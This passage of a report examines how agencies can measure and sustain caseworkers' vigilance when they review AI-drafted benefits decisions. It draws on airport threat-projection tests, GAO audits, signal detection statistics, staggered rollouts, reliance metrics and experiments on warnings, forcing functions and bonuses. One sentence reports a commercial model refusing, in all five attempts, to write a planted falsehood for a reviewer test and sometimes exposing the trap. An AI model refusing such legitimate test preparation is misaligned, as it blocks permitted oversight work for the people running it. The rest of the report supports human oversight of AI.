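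Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which scores were reliable for checked baggage (above 0.7) but not for cabin bags (0.58 at most). High detection rates may have caused a ceiling effect there too. A 2017 study found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. With only two or three covert tests per screener, as in the 2025 paper, a real link would be easy to miss in a small sample. The newer result is more convincing because it rests on more data, but it comes from a single airport. Its scores were also based on an average of 1,072 projections per screener, so a score based on 100 would probably predict performance less well.

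### How the US used its results

Airport security also shows how an agency can run such tests for years without making good use of them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening at about 440 US airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined the TSA's testing in *Aviation Security* (2016). In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports sent headquarters no projection results. Some new X-ray machines had incompatible software and ran without projections for long periods, while some older ones required staff to upload the data by hand. Headquarters had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

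The TSA used the results it did receive to replace images that were too easy or too hard, but it did not analyse national trends in screeners' performance, so nobody was using the system to check whether detection was getting worse across the country. Managers at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used their own results to decide which screeners needed training.

The covert tests had a more serious flaw, which was that local TSA staff ran most of them at their own airports. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on the local ones, which suggested that the earlier results had overstated their performance. At seven of the ten airports, officials told GAO that they struggled to find testers whom screeners would not recognise.

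GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by airports with tests run by headquarters teams and found that airports still reported higher detection rates at passenger checkpoints, by more than the limit the TSA had set for trustworthy results. One screener told the auditors that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during testing. For checked baggage, the two sets of results stayed within the limit, perhaps because those screeners don't meet the person who brings the bag.

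The TSA was meanwhile reporting the airports' figures to the White House budget office as a measure of screeners' performance. Since 2015, its headquarters inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none. The TSA accepted the recommendations in both audits.

A benefits agency could easily repeat these mistakes. An office manager who chooses the planted errors, decides when to use them and reports the results can make her office look good, and she has a reason to. An outside team should run at least some of the tests, using the same kinds of error so that the agency can compare the results. Headquarters also needs to record how many planted errors each office received, because otherwise it could mistake a missing report for a lack of problems.

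### What carries over to casework

The most useful lesson from airports may be that planted errors can be a permanent part of the job. Screeners know that projections can appear on any day, so the airport measures their usual vigilance. An office that runs drills for only two weeks a year might measure reviewers when they are most alert and learn little about their vigilance during the rest of the year.

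The techniques themselves carry over less easily, because a bag differs from a case file in two ways. The first is that every projection has a known right answer. A gun is a threat in almost any bag, so an airport can use one image thousands of times without knowing what else the bag contains. But whether a statement in a benefits decision is wrong depends on the claimant's circumstances. Counting three months of wages in a single month is a mistake only if the claimant received back pay and the rules require the office to spread it over the three months. Software could plant simple errors, such as a wrong name or two swapped digits, but an expert would have to prepare and check subtler ones. Experts might disagree on some questions, such as whether two people live together as a couple. Those questions make poor tests, even though they may be where claimants most need a careful reviewer.

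The second difference is that a screener can inspect a bag again within seconds of removing the fictional weapon. A reviewer who has found a planted error may have to read a corrected draft from the beginning, and she may already have written to the claimant or asked a colleague for advice. The extra work for the reviewer is fairly small. If she checks 20 drafts a day and 2.9 percent of them contain planted errors, she repeats about three reviews a week. Preparing the errors takes more work. If an expert needs half an hour for each error, 100 errors take 50 hours. The office could use each error more than once by giving altered copies of the same decided claims to many reviewers, as in a delayed drill, but reviewers might then warn one another.

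The biggest obstacle to scoring individual reviewers is that each one checks too few drafts. At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, a reviewer who checks 20 drafts a day would take about 172 working days to see 100 planted errors. At a rate of one in a thousand, she would take 5,000 working days, or more than 20 years, and 30 reviewers together would take about 167 working days. Even 100 errors might not give a reliability of 0.7 in casework, since reliability depends on how much reviewers differ and how hard the errors are.

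Offices also need to be careful when they use a detection rate from planted errors in the formula for undetected errors. If reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors but only 79 percent of real ones, the office will think they miss 10 percent of real errors when they actually miss 21 percent, and it will underestimate the number of wrong decisions reaching claimants by about half.

Airports use covert tests as a check on projection scores, and a benefits agency could do something similar with invented claims. An auditor would submit a complete application with a feature the AI is known to handle badly, such as a back payment, and see whether the agency made the wrong decision. Like a covert test, this would test the whole process, including the AI's own error and anything that happens after the reviewer's approval. But it would take much more work than planting an error in a draft, because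 the auditor would need a fictional claimant whose identity and documents pass the agency's other checks.

A benefits office could improve on airport screening by mixing altered drafts with drafts that experts have confirmed as correct, which would let it measure false alarms as well as detections.

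## Detecting a decline in test results and work records

The European airport in the 2025 study collected more than a million responses to projected threats in four years. A benefits office might collect only a few dozen responses to planted errors in a year, and it has to use these to judge whether its reviewers are getting worse. It also has to find the cause of any decline, because a new model, new staff or harder claims can lower the detection rate as much as months of exposure can. Work records are easier to collect than responses to planted errors and cover every draft, but they are weaker evidence.

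### How many planted errors a trend needs

Suppose reviewers caught 80 percent of planted errors in the first half of the year, and the agency wants to know whether they caught only 70 percent in the second. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of planted errors it needs in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a change that never happened at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of noticing a real one at 80 percent. To detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the office needs about 290 planted errors in each period.

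At one planted error per 1,000 drafts, a reviewer who checks 4,400 drafts a year encounters only about four of them, so the office has to pool results across reviewers. The table shows how many reviewers an office would need to compare one half-year with the next.

| Fall in detection rate | Planted errors per half-year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | about 500 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | about 130 |
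| 80% to 60% | 78 | about 36 |
| 80% to 50% | 36 | about 16 |

An office with 30 reviewers would collect about 66 test results per half-year. If detection fell to 70 percent, the office would miss the decline about three times in four, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that detection had held steady. The office could pool its results with those of other offices or compare whole years. It could also plant one error in about every 230 drafts, which would give it 290 results per half-year, but planting errors more often might make reviewers more alert.

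The formula assumes that every result is independent, but each reviewer contributes several results, and some reviewers are better than others. *The batched stepped wedge design*, a paper on trials that introduce a change group by group, warns that sample sizes must allow for such grouping. If 29 reviewers each met ten planted errors, and results from the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the 290 results would carry as much information as 200 independent ones. Testing the same reviewers in both periods makes up for much of this loss, because lasting differences between them cancel out.

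Planted errors also differ in difficulty, often more than their designers expect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with programmers and an AI agent, participants fixed the hidden defect in 75 percent of attempts at the easiest task and 8 percent at the hardest. This gap had not appeared when the researchers piloted the tasks. If an office reuses five or six planted errors, a single unusually easy or hard one could make its detection rate jump or fall.

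In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test whether medical AI models have lost accuracy after release, which would also suit tests of reviewers. Before looking at any data, a hospital would set the largest drop it will tolerate and the rate of false alarms it will accept. It would then test whether the real drop exceeds that tolerance. They also warn that averages can hide a decline within particular groups of patients. Averages can hide a decline within groups of claims too, but an office that wants to follow self-employed claimants separately needs another 290 planted errors per period for that group.

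Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. An office that made twelve independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would have a 46 percent chance of at least one. Control charts handle repeated checks better. In one common type, the cumulative sum chart, the office adds up each month's shortfall below the expected detection rate and investigates once the total passes a limit it set in advance. Dolin and colleagues cite researchers who used such charts to track changes in the data going into medical AI.

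### Reluctance and lost ability

Even a clear fall in detection can mean that reviewers have become either less willing to object (a higher criterion, c) or less able to tell wrong drafts from right ones (a lower sensitivity, d′). In the invented results below, detection falls from 80 to 60 percent in both later cases.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
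| Later, more reluctant | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Later, less able | 60% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.23 |

An office that recorded only detection rates could not distinguish the two later cases, and would probably choose the wrong response half the time.

A higher c isn't always a fault, since objecting to sound drafts has a cost too. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best threshold in tests of how well people check AI output. (They work for an institute that is developing such a test commercially.) The threshold is a ratio. It states how many times more likely the evidence in the file must be if the draft is wrong than if it is right before the reviewer should object:

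β* = (share of drafts that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (stakes of a right draft ÷ stakes of a wrong draft)

The stakes of a right draft are the benefit of approving it plus the harm of rejecting it by mistake. The stakes of a wrong draft are the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong, there are 49 right drafts for each wrong one, so the first fraction is 49. The threshold reviewers apply is e raised to the power d′ × c, which is 1.6 at launch and 5.7 in the middle row. The launch threshold is therefore best if a wrong draft matters about 31 times as much as a right one, and the later threshold is best if it matters about 9 times as much. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is 30 times as serious as a needless delay has reason to worry about the middle row, but one that puts the ratio at nine could conclude that its reviewers were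 too strict at launch.

Measuring the criterion, c, requires false alarms, and careful caseworkers may produce very few. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a false alarm rate that starts near zero has no room to fall, so a more cautious criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity. By the formula for comparing percentages, an office needs about 190 drafts that experts have confirmed as correct in each period to detect a fall in false alarms from 10 to 3 percent, and more than 2,000 to detect a fall from 1 to 0.3 percent.

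Perfect scores are also a problem, because the formulas for d′ and c both use the function z, and z(100%) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues therefore replaced a perfect score on N trials with 1 − 1/(2N). With this correction, a reviewer who catches four errors out of four is scored at 87.5 percent, and one who catches 40 out of 40 at 98.75 percent. The scores differ only because the second reviewer had more trials. This is another reason to calculate d′ and c for an office rather than for a person.

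Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found in an experiment that a threshold can move while overall accuracy stays the same. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of 16. Some worked without AI help, while others saw AI recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time. The groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before accepting a theme. Their c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. In both groups that saw recommendations, the threshold also dropped between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but it held steady among people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold.

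The study measured how readily people accepted a theme, which differs slightly from how readily they object to an AI's mistake. Participants also received feedback only on the first ten puzzles, so feedback changed along with exposure. The result is still a warning for offices that track the accuracy of final decisions, because accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift.

A fall in d′ doesn't prove that reviewers have lost skill, either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, lists badly designed screens, poorly placed cues and too little time among the reasons people fail to notice a problem. If a software update moves the payslip three clicks further away, d′ may fall the next day even though the reviewers are as capable as before.

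### Separating exposure from other causes

If every office starts using the AI on the same day, any later change in the model, the rules or the claims will look like an effect of exposure. An agency can avoid this by introducing the system in stages, so that on any given date some offices have used it longer than others. The table shows how long three groups of offices would have used it at each test.

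| Start date | End of March | End of June | End of September | End of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| April | none | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| July | none | none | 3 months | 6 months |

If longer exposure lowers detection, the offices that started in January should do worse in September than those that started in July, even though both use the same model under the same rules. If a model update in August caused the decline, all three groups should drop between June and September. The agency has to choose the starting order at random. Otherwise the most enthusiastic offices may volunteer to go first, and the agency won't be able to separate the effect of their enthusiasm from the effect of their longer exposure.

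Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) shows that if an effect depends on calendar time and the analyst models it as depending on length of exposure, or the reverse, the estimate can have the wrong sign. An agency could then conclude that months of use had made its reviewers more careful when they had become less careful.

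Analysts have traditionally assumed that an effect appears at once and stays constant. According to *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, this assumption can be severely misleading when the effect changes with exposure. It would be especially bad for studying vigilance, because the agency wants to know whether the effect grows. Lee and colleagues considered only effects that vary on one scale at a time. In a real office, exposure and model updates may both matter, and the agency would need more offices and more start dates to separate their effects.

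Planted errors need to stay equally hard to spot over time. The simplest way to achieve this is to store the altered drafts as fixed text instead of asking the model for a new mistake each time. When Peh and colleagues told a current commercial model to state a falsehood about a test-taker's documents, it refused in all five attempts and sometimes gave the trap away by explaining why. They now insert errors with code instead. But a stored draft may stand out once a new model writes in a different style. After an update, the office could rewrite its planted errors in the new style, then give half the reviewers the old versions and half the new ones to check whether both are equally hard to spot.

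Staff turnover can lower an office's detection rate even when no individual reviewer gets worse. Suppose 30 reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors, ten of them leave, and their replacements catch 65 percent. The office's rate falls to 75 percent, although the 20 who stayed are as vigilant as before. Reporting results separately for reviewers who were present throughout solves this problem, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the most careful reviewers may be the ones who leave.

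To find out whether claims have become harder, experts can re-review files from both periods in random order, with the dates and the original reviewer's decision removed. This keeps them from adjusting their judgments to fit what managers expect. If the experts disagree with each other more often about the later files, the work has probably become harder.

Blind re-review is less useful as the main measure of detection because uncaught errors are rare. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, about one approved draft in 245 contains an error. Experts who reread 1,000 approved drafts would find about four. Re-review can show that planted errors are unrealistically easy if experts find far more missed errors than the drill results predict, but only a very large re-review would reveal a trend.

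Periods of unaided work help to distinguish loss of skill from loss of attention. Each month the office could send reviewers a small random share of claims without the AI's draft and have experts check the results. If reviewers' unaided accuracy holds steady while they catch fewer planted errors, they can still do the work but are checking less. If both measures fall, reviewers may be losing the skill or the claims may have become harder, so the office also needs the re-review. The unaided claims also let the office keep comparing work with and without the AI after the staggered rollout has reached every office.

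### Overrides and reliance

Besides planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues list several signals that an organisation could monitor without testing anyone. Most of these signals apply to casework as well as to the supervision of AI agents. The last column of the table adds a harmless explanation for each warning sign.

| Signal | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls while approval rates stay the same, or doesn't rise for more complex work | Reviewers have become faster with practice |
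| Override rate | Reviewers disagree less over time, or less as the work gets more complex | The model has improved |
| Requests for evidence | Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | Drafts now quote the evidence |
| Style of the output | It becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | The supplier has released a new version |
| Audits of past decisions | Auditors find more errors that reviewers approved | Auditors have become stricter |

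The paper lists ideas but doesn't test how well any of them predicts missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues label the signals about evidence and style as their own new proposals.

The override rate is the most tempting signal because agencies already have it. As the comparison of the older and newer models showed, it can fall just because the AI makes fewer errors. With false alarms included, the formula is:

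Override rate = (AI error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct drafts × false alarm rate)

Suppose the AI errs in 5 percent of drafts, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors while wrongly rejecting 1 percent of correct drafts. They override 5 percent of all drafts. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2 percent, the override rate drops to 2.6 percent even though the reviewers haven't changed. The rate would also drop to 2.6 percent if the old model stayed in place and reviewers began to catch only a third of its errors.

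Fewer overrides can be an improvement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that a tendency to accept the advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen it when the person is more accurate.

An override rate also leaves out what the reviewer would have decided alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) account for this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They count only the cases in which a person's own answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whose answer she followed. Her *reliance level* is the share of these disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer. By their definition, she over-relies if this level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and always picks the one more likely to be right. This definition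 describes a person's overall habit, whereas Hunter and colleagues' definition applies to a single problem.

Take 100 invented claims on which a reviewer and the AI disagree and one of them is right.

| | Claims from employees | Claims from the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 60 | 40 |
| AI is right | 54 | 10 |
| Reviewer is right | 6 | 30 |
| Reviewer follows the AI | 50 | 20 |

Always following the AI would give 64 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker follows it only on employees' claims and gets 84 right, with a reliance level of 60 percent. The reviewer's level is 70 percent, so she over-relies. If she picks at random within each type of claim, she gets 66 right, which is 18 short of the ideal.

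Guo and colleagues split this shortfall by asking how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she also had to follow the AI 70 times. She would follow it on all 60 employees' claims and ten of the others, and get 79 right. Five of the 18 lost decisions therefore come from following the AI too often, which they call *reliance loss*. The other 13 come from following it on the wrong claims, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the most that combining the two answers could add, here 20 (84 minus 64), which gives 0.25 and 0.65. Learning that the AI handles self-employed claims badly would help this reviewer far more than a general warning to trust it less.

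A reanalysis of published experiments found a similar pattern. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone did better than almost every combination of person and AI. Even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from the human answers, so encouraging people in that experiment to override the AI more often would have been a mistake.

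The method requires the reviewer's own answer before she sees the AI's draft, and ordinary casework doesn't record this. An office could ask reviewers to write down their answers first on a random sample of claims. But Mitchell and colleagues note that doing so makes people less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, so reviewers would probably show better judgment on the sample than in their normal work. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case file is different, because a statistical model can fit the quirks of past cases and set the ideal higher than anyone could achieve.

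### Review time, evidence and confidence

Click records can be more specific than approval counts. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) grouped people by their mouse and page activity. In one pattern linked to high over-reliance, people switched back and forth between the AI's page and the task, scrolling once through the AI's answer each time before clicking. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be opening the draft, scrolling to the bottom and approving it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking whether people open an AI's sources and ask follow-up questions, since heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look fine.

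*Looks Fine to Me* tests such signals in the most detail. In each of two rounds, its 36 participants each received one correct program, one that visibly failed its checks, and one that passed them despite a silent defect. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts.

People's confidence in the finished program was a very poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were hardly more confident when they had fixed it. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing one person's ratings with each other. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. Some people give higher ratings than others,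 so an office could not use these scores to compare its staff.

Time was a stronger signal. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. However, the longer figure includes time spent repairing the program, so part of the gap resulted from finding the defect. An office that wants to use review time should measure only the time before the reviewer's first correction. It should also compare claims of similar length and expect times to fall in the first weeks as people learn the software.

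People spent more of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62 percent) than when they missed it (43 percent), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Scoring reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong behavior.

The number of checks was also uninformative, because nearly everyone checked something. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required test. Finding the defect depended on whether the check was relevant to it. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its program ignored the refunds. Only a test that included a refund revealed this. Rerunning the supplied example did not, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Across all the tasks, 35 attempts produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those the participant looked at the evidence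 and didn't see what it meant.

For the benefits office, the most useful log entry is therefore a specific one, such as whether the reviewer opened the payslip on a claim whose outcome depends on income. A count of all the documents she opened would be much less useful. Even the specific entry can only show that she didn't check the income against the payslip, because she may have opened it and still misread it.

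The experiment also suggests that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts (50 percent) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between. However, the second group included only six people, and they did not all face the same tasks as the first group. The paper's figures also don't quite add up. It reports a detection rate of 40 percent for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 out of 35, but the two groups total only 13 detections. If the missing detection belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 percent.

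Detection rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. One said that failing a task he had felt sure of made him suspect "a trap in the questions". Participants checked no more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better. Practice could also explain some of the gain.

Given both findings, an office that plants an error the day after a well-publicised system failure, or soon after telling reviewers about the last error they missed, may catch them at their most careful and overstate their usual vigilance. It should spread planted errors at random over the whole period and record what reviewers had recently learned about the system. The study measured changes within a single session of short Python exercises, mostly among people in their twenties, so it can't show how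 long these effects would last in an office.

### Gaming and surveillance

Reviewers can easily fake the signals in work logs once they know the signals are monitored. A reviewer can open the payslip in a second window without reading it, let a draft sit for two minutes before approving it, or change a comma to keep their override rate up. Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find the mistake. An office can therefore use them to check whether its log signals still indicate careful review. If reviewers who don't open the payslip miss more planted errors, it is worth continuing to track who opens it. If that link disappears a year later, reviewers have probably learned to open the payslip without reading it.

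People can also work differently when they know they are being monitored. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students look for tools among pictures of other objects, once while two video cameras filmed them and once without cameras. When 2 percent of the displays contained a tool, the 97 students in the analysis missed 30.7 percent of the tools on camera and 33.4 percent off camera. Being filmed made them slightly more willing to report a tool but did not reliably change their ability to tell whether one was present. The effect was small and nobody has shown that it lasts, but an office that starts logging in month six could mistake it for a recovery. Logging from the first day avoids this problem.

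Mitchell and colleagues leave open how organisations should balance better oversight against the staff surveillance their signals involve. The answer depends partly on how much detail the measurement needs. Managers can track an office's detection rate over time using group totals, so they have no statistical reason to see any individual's review times. A reviewer who knows that her manager can look up her times also has a good reason to fake them.

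The most intrusive measures have the least evidence to support them. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore glasses that tracked their gaze and watches that recorded their heart rate and breathing. The watch readings did not differ between the defects people caught and those they missed. Some gaze measures initially differed, but the differences vanished or reversed when the researchers compared the defects each person caught with those the same person missed. An agency that put such devices on its caseworkers would collect a lot of personal data but learn almost nothing about whether they had noticed the back payment.

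## What agencies can do when detection falls

An agency can use planted errors, unaided claims and blind re-reviews to work out roughly why its reviewers are missing more mistakes. The cause matters because most remedies address only one. A course on the income rules, for example, won't help a reviewer who knows them but no longer opens the payslip. Researchers have tested several remedies, but mostly in single sessions of 20 minutes or less, so it is usually unclear whether the benefit would last even a week.

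### Answering before seeing the draft

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to anchor on it. Agencies can counter this by having reviewers record their own answer before the software shows the AI's. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. It suits reviewers who still have the skill to decide a claim but have stopped using it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

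| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing features more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The effects of the three features did not differ reliably, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved reliably.

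Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, people in the forcing groups got about 67 percent of those questions right, compared with 72 percent for those who saw explanations at once. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing could do more harm than good with an accurate system. When the AI is wrong on only 2 percent of drafts, a 19-point gain on those drafts is much smaller than a five-point loss on the other 98 percent.

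People who first judge a case correctly on their own may still change their answer after seeing the AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged it afterwards. But once the first group had seen the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43 percent were right, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34 percent at the same step. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict. Many more chose a "medium" probability of guilt, apparently as a compromise. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also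 found no lasting advantage from judging first.

An agency that asks reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's should therefore keep that first answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a third person. If a reviewer's income figure differs from the AI's, for example, the software could send the claim to someone else instead of inviting her to reconsider. Asking for a first answer may still fail in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three features meant to force people to think for themselves did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

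The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the work herself before checking the draft, which uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. In a quicker version, she provides only the fact the claim depends on, such as the monthly income shown on the payslip. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly but did not rise reliably on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

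### Making errors cheaper to find

If reviewers skip checks because checking takes too long, the agency can make it quicker. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), explanations help only when they make checking quicker. In the paper's first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall when the AI's answer was wrong.

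The drawn route made no reliable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, where following a route is far easier than solving the maze, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help on mazes of any size. In a small follow-up, the route changed color after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

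The written reasons in a draft benefits decision are like the list of directions, since the reviewer still has to compare each statement with the file. Showing the relevant line of the payslip, including the dates it covers, next to the draft's income figure would be closer to the drawn route. This would require a software change but little extra time per claim. Its effect might also last longer than that of a warning, because it makes every check easier and doesn't rely on memory, but the maze sessions, at about 20 minutes, were too short to test this.

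The mazes were a favorable test because the AI's mistake was always visible on the screen. But if a draft omits an allowance, the software has no figure to link to a document. Most explanations may not make checking much easier. That would be consistent with a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI (cited in Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*).

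### Warnings and practice with failures

Reviewers who trust the system too much may need to learn that it fails, and how. The easiest way is to tell them. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, 198 people sorted images of tissue by the color of most of the cells, with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. People who had read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes misclassified about 17 percent of those samples, compared with 30 percent for people who had not. After the AI was removed, the rates were roughly 14 and 28 percent, but the whole task took only about 14 minutes, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. In another experiment, people who had received the warning still made more errors than people who had worked without AI from the start.

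The wording of accuracy figures also matters. In an experiment with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its mistakes less than those who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. An office could therefore tell reviewers that one draft in 50 is wrong, rather than that the system is 98 percent accurate, and give examples of the usual mistakes.

Other evidence on warnings is mixed. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment were just as likely to follow an AI after learning that it might lead them to discriminate. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes a flight simulation in which people did better if they had been told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system's output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that instructions cannot prevent the bias but may reduce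 it. A warning takes almost no effort, so an office might as well give one, but it should test reviewers again before assuming that the warning worked.

Experiencing failures can have a stronger effect than hearing about them, but perhaps only for the type of failure experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer problems, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.

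If this pattern holds in casework, a reviewer who has practised on drafts with missing allowances will look for missing allowances but may still accept a wrong income figure. Training should cover each serious kind of mistake the system makes, so an expert has to prepare several sets of cases. The office will probably also need to repeat the training, because in *Looks Fine to Me* programmers seemed to become less alert after only one correct task following a visible failure.

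### Breaks, rotation and unaided work

Breaks address fatigue, so an office should consider them if reviewers miss more planted errors late in a shift than early on. Breaks restored vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, but airport screeners' detection fell over a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. A lower hourly target may therefore work as well as a break for caseworkers. A similar option is to rotate reviewers between AI drafts and other duties, which Mitchell and colleagues propose but do not test.

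Agencies can address loss of skill by having officials regularly work without the AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, which summarizes a discussion among business-school researchers, Prasanna Tambe suggests removing the AI periodically to keep people's skills sharp. Nobody has shown how much practice caseworkers would need. If handling a claim without the AI takes 25 minutes longer than checking a draft, doing two a week would add 50 minutes, a little over 2 percent of a 37-hour week.

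Practice alone may not be enough, because people can learn a system's mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment, people who had not been warned kept misclassifying the same kind of sample when they worked without the AI. A reviewer who has learned an AI's mistake about back payments could likewise repeat it on unaided claims. An expert should check these claims and show her any mistakes soon afterwards, which adds to the cost.

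### Rewards for independent answers

A reviewer who can judge claims well may still not check the AI's answer, because checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether money could change this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants could accept the AI's label or choose their own. One group earned a fixed amount per correct answer. The other two groups earned less per correct answer but could get a bonus for correctly classifying an image themselves. One of these groups could earn the bonus on every image, and the other only on images where the AI had low confidence in its label.

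| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image made people look more independent without making them more accurate. Participants often chose to classify an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer, and some said they did this for the money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy where human judgment was most useful, but people found the work more demanding and completed fewer images. By a rough calculation, they gave 15.4 correct answers each, compared with 16.3 in the group without a bonus. The session lasted about 12 minutes and had no follow-up.

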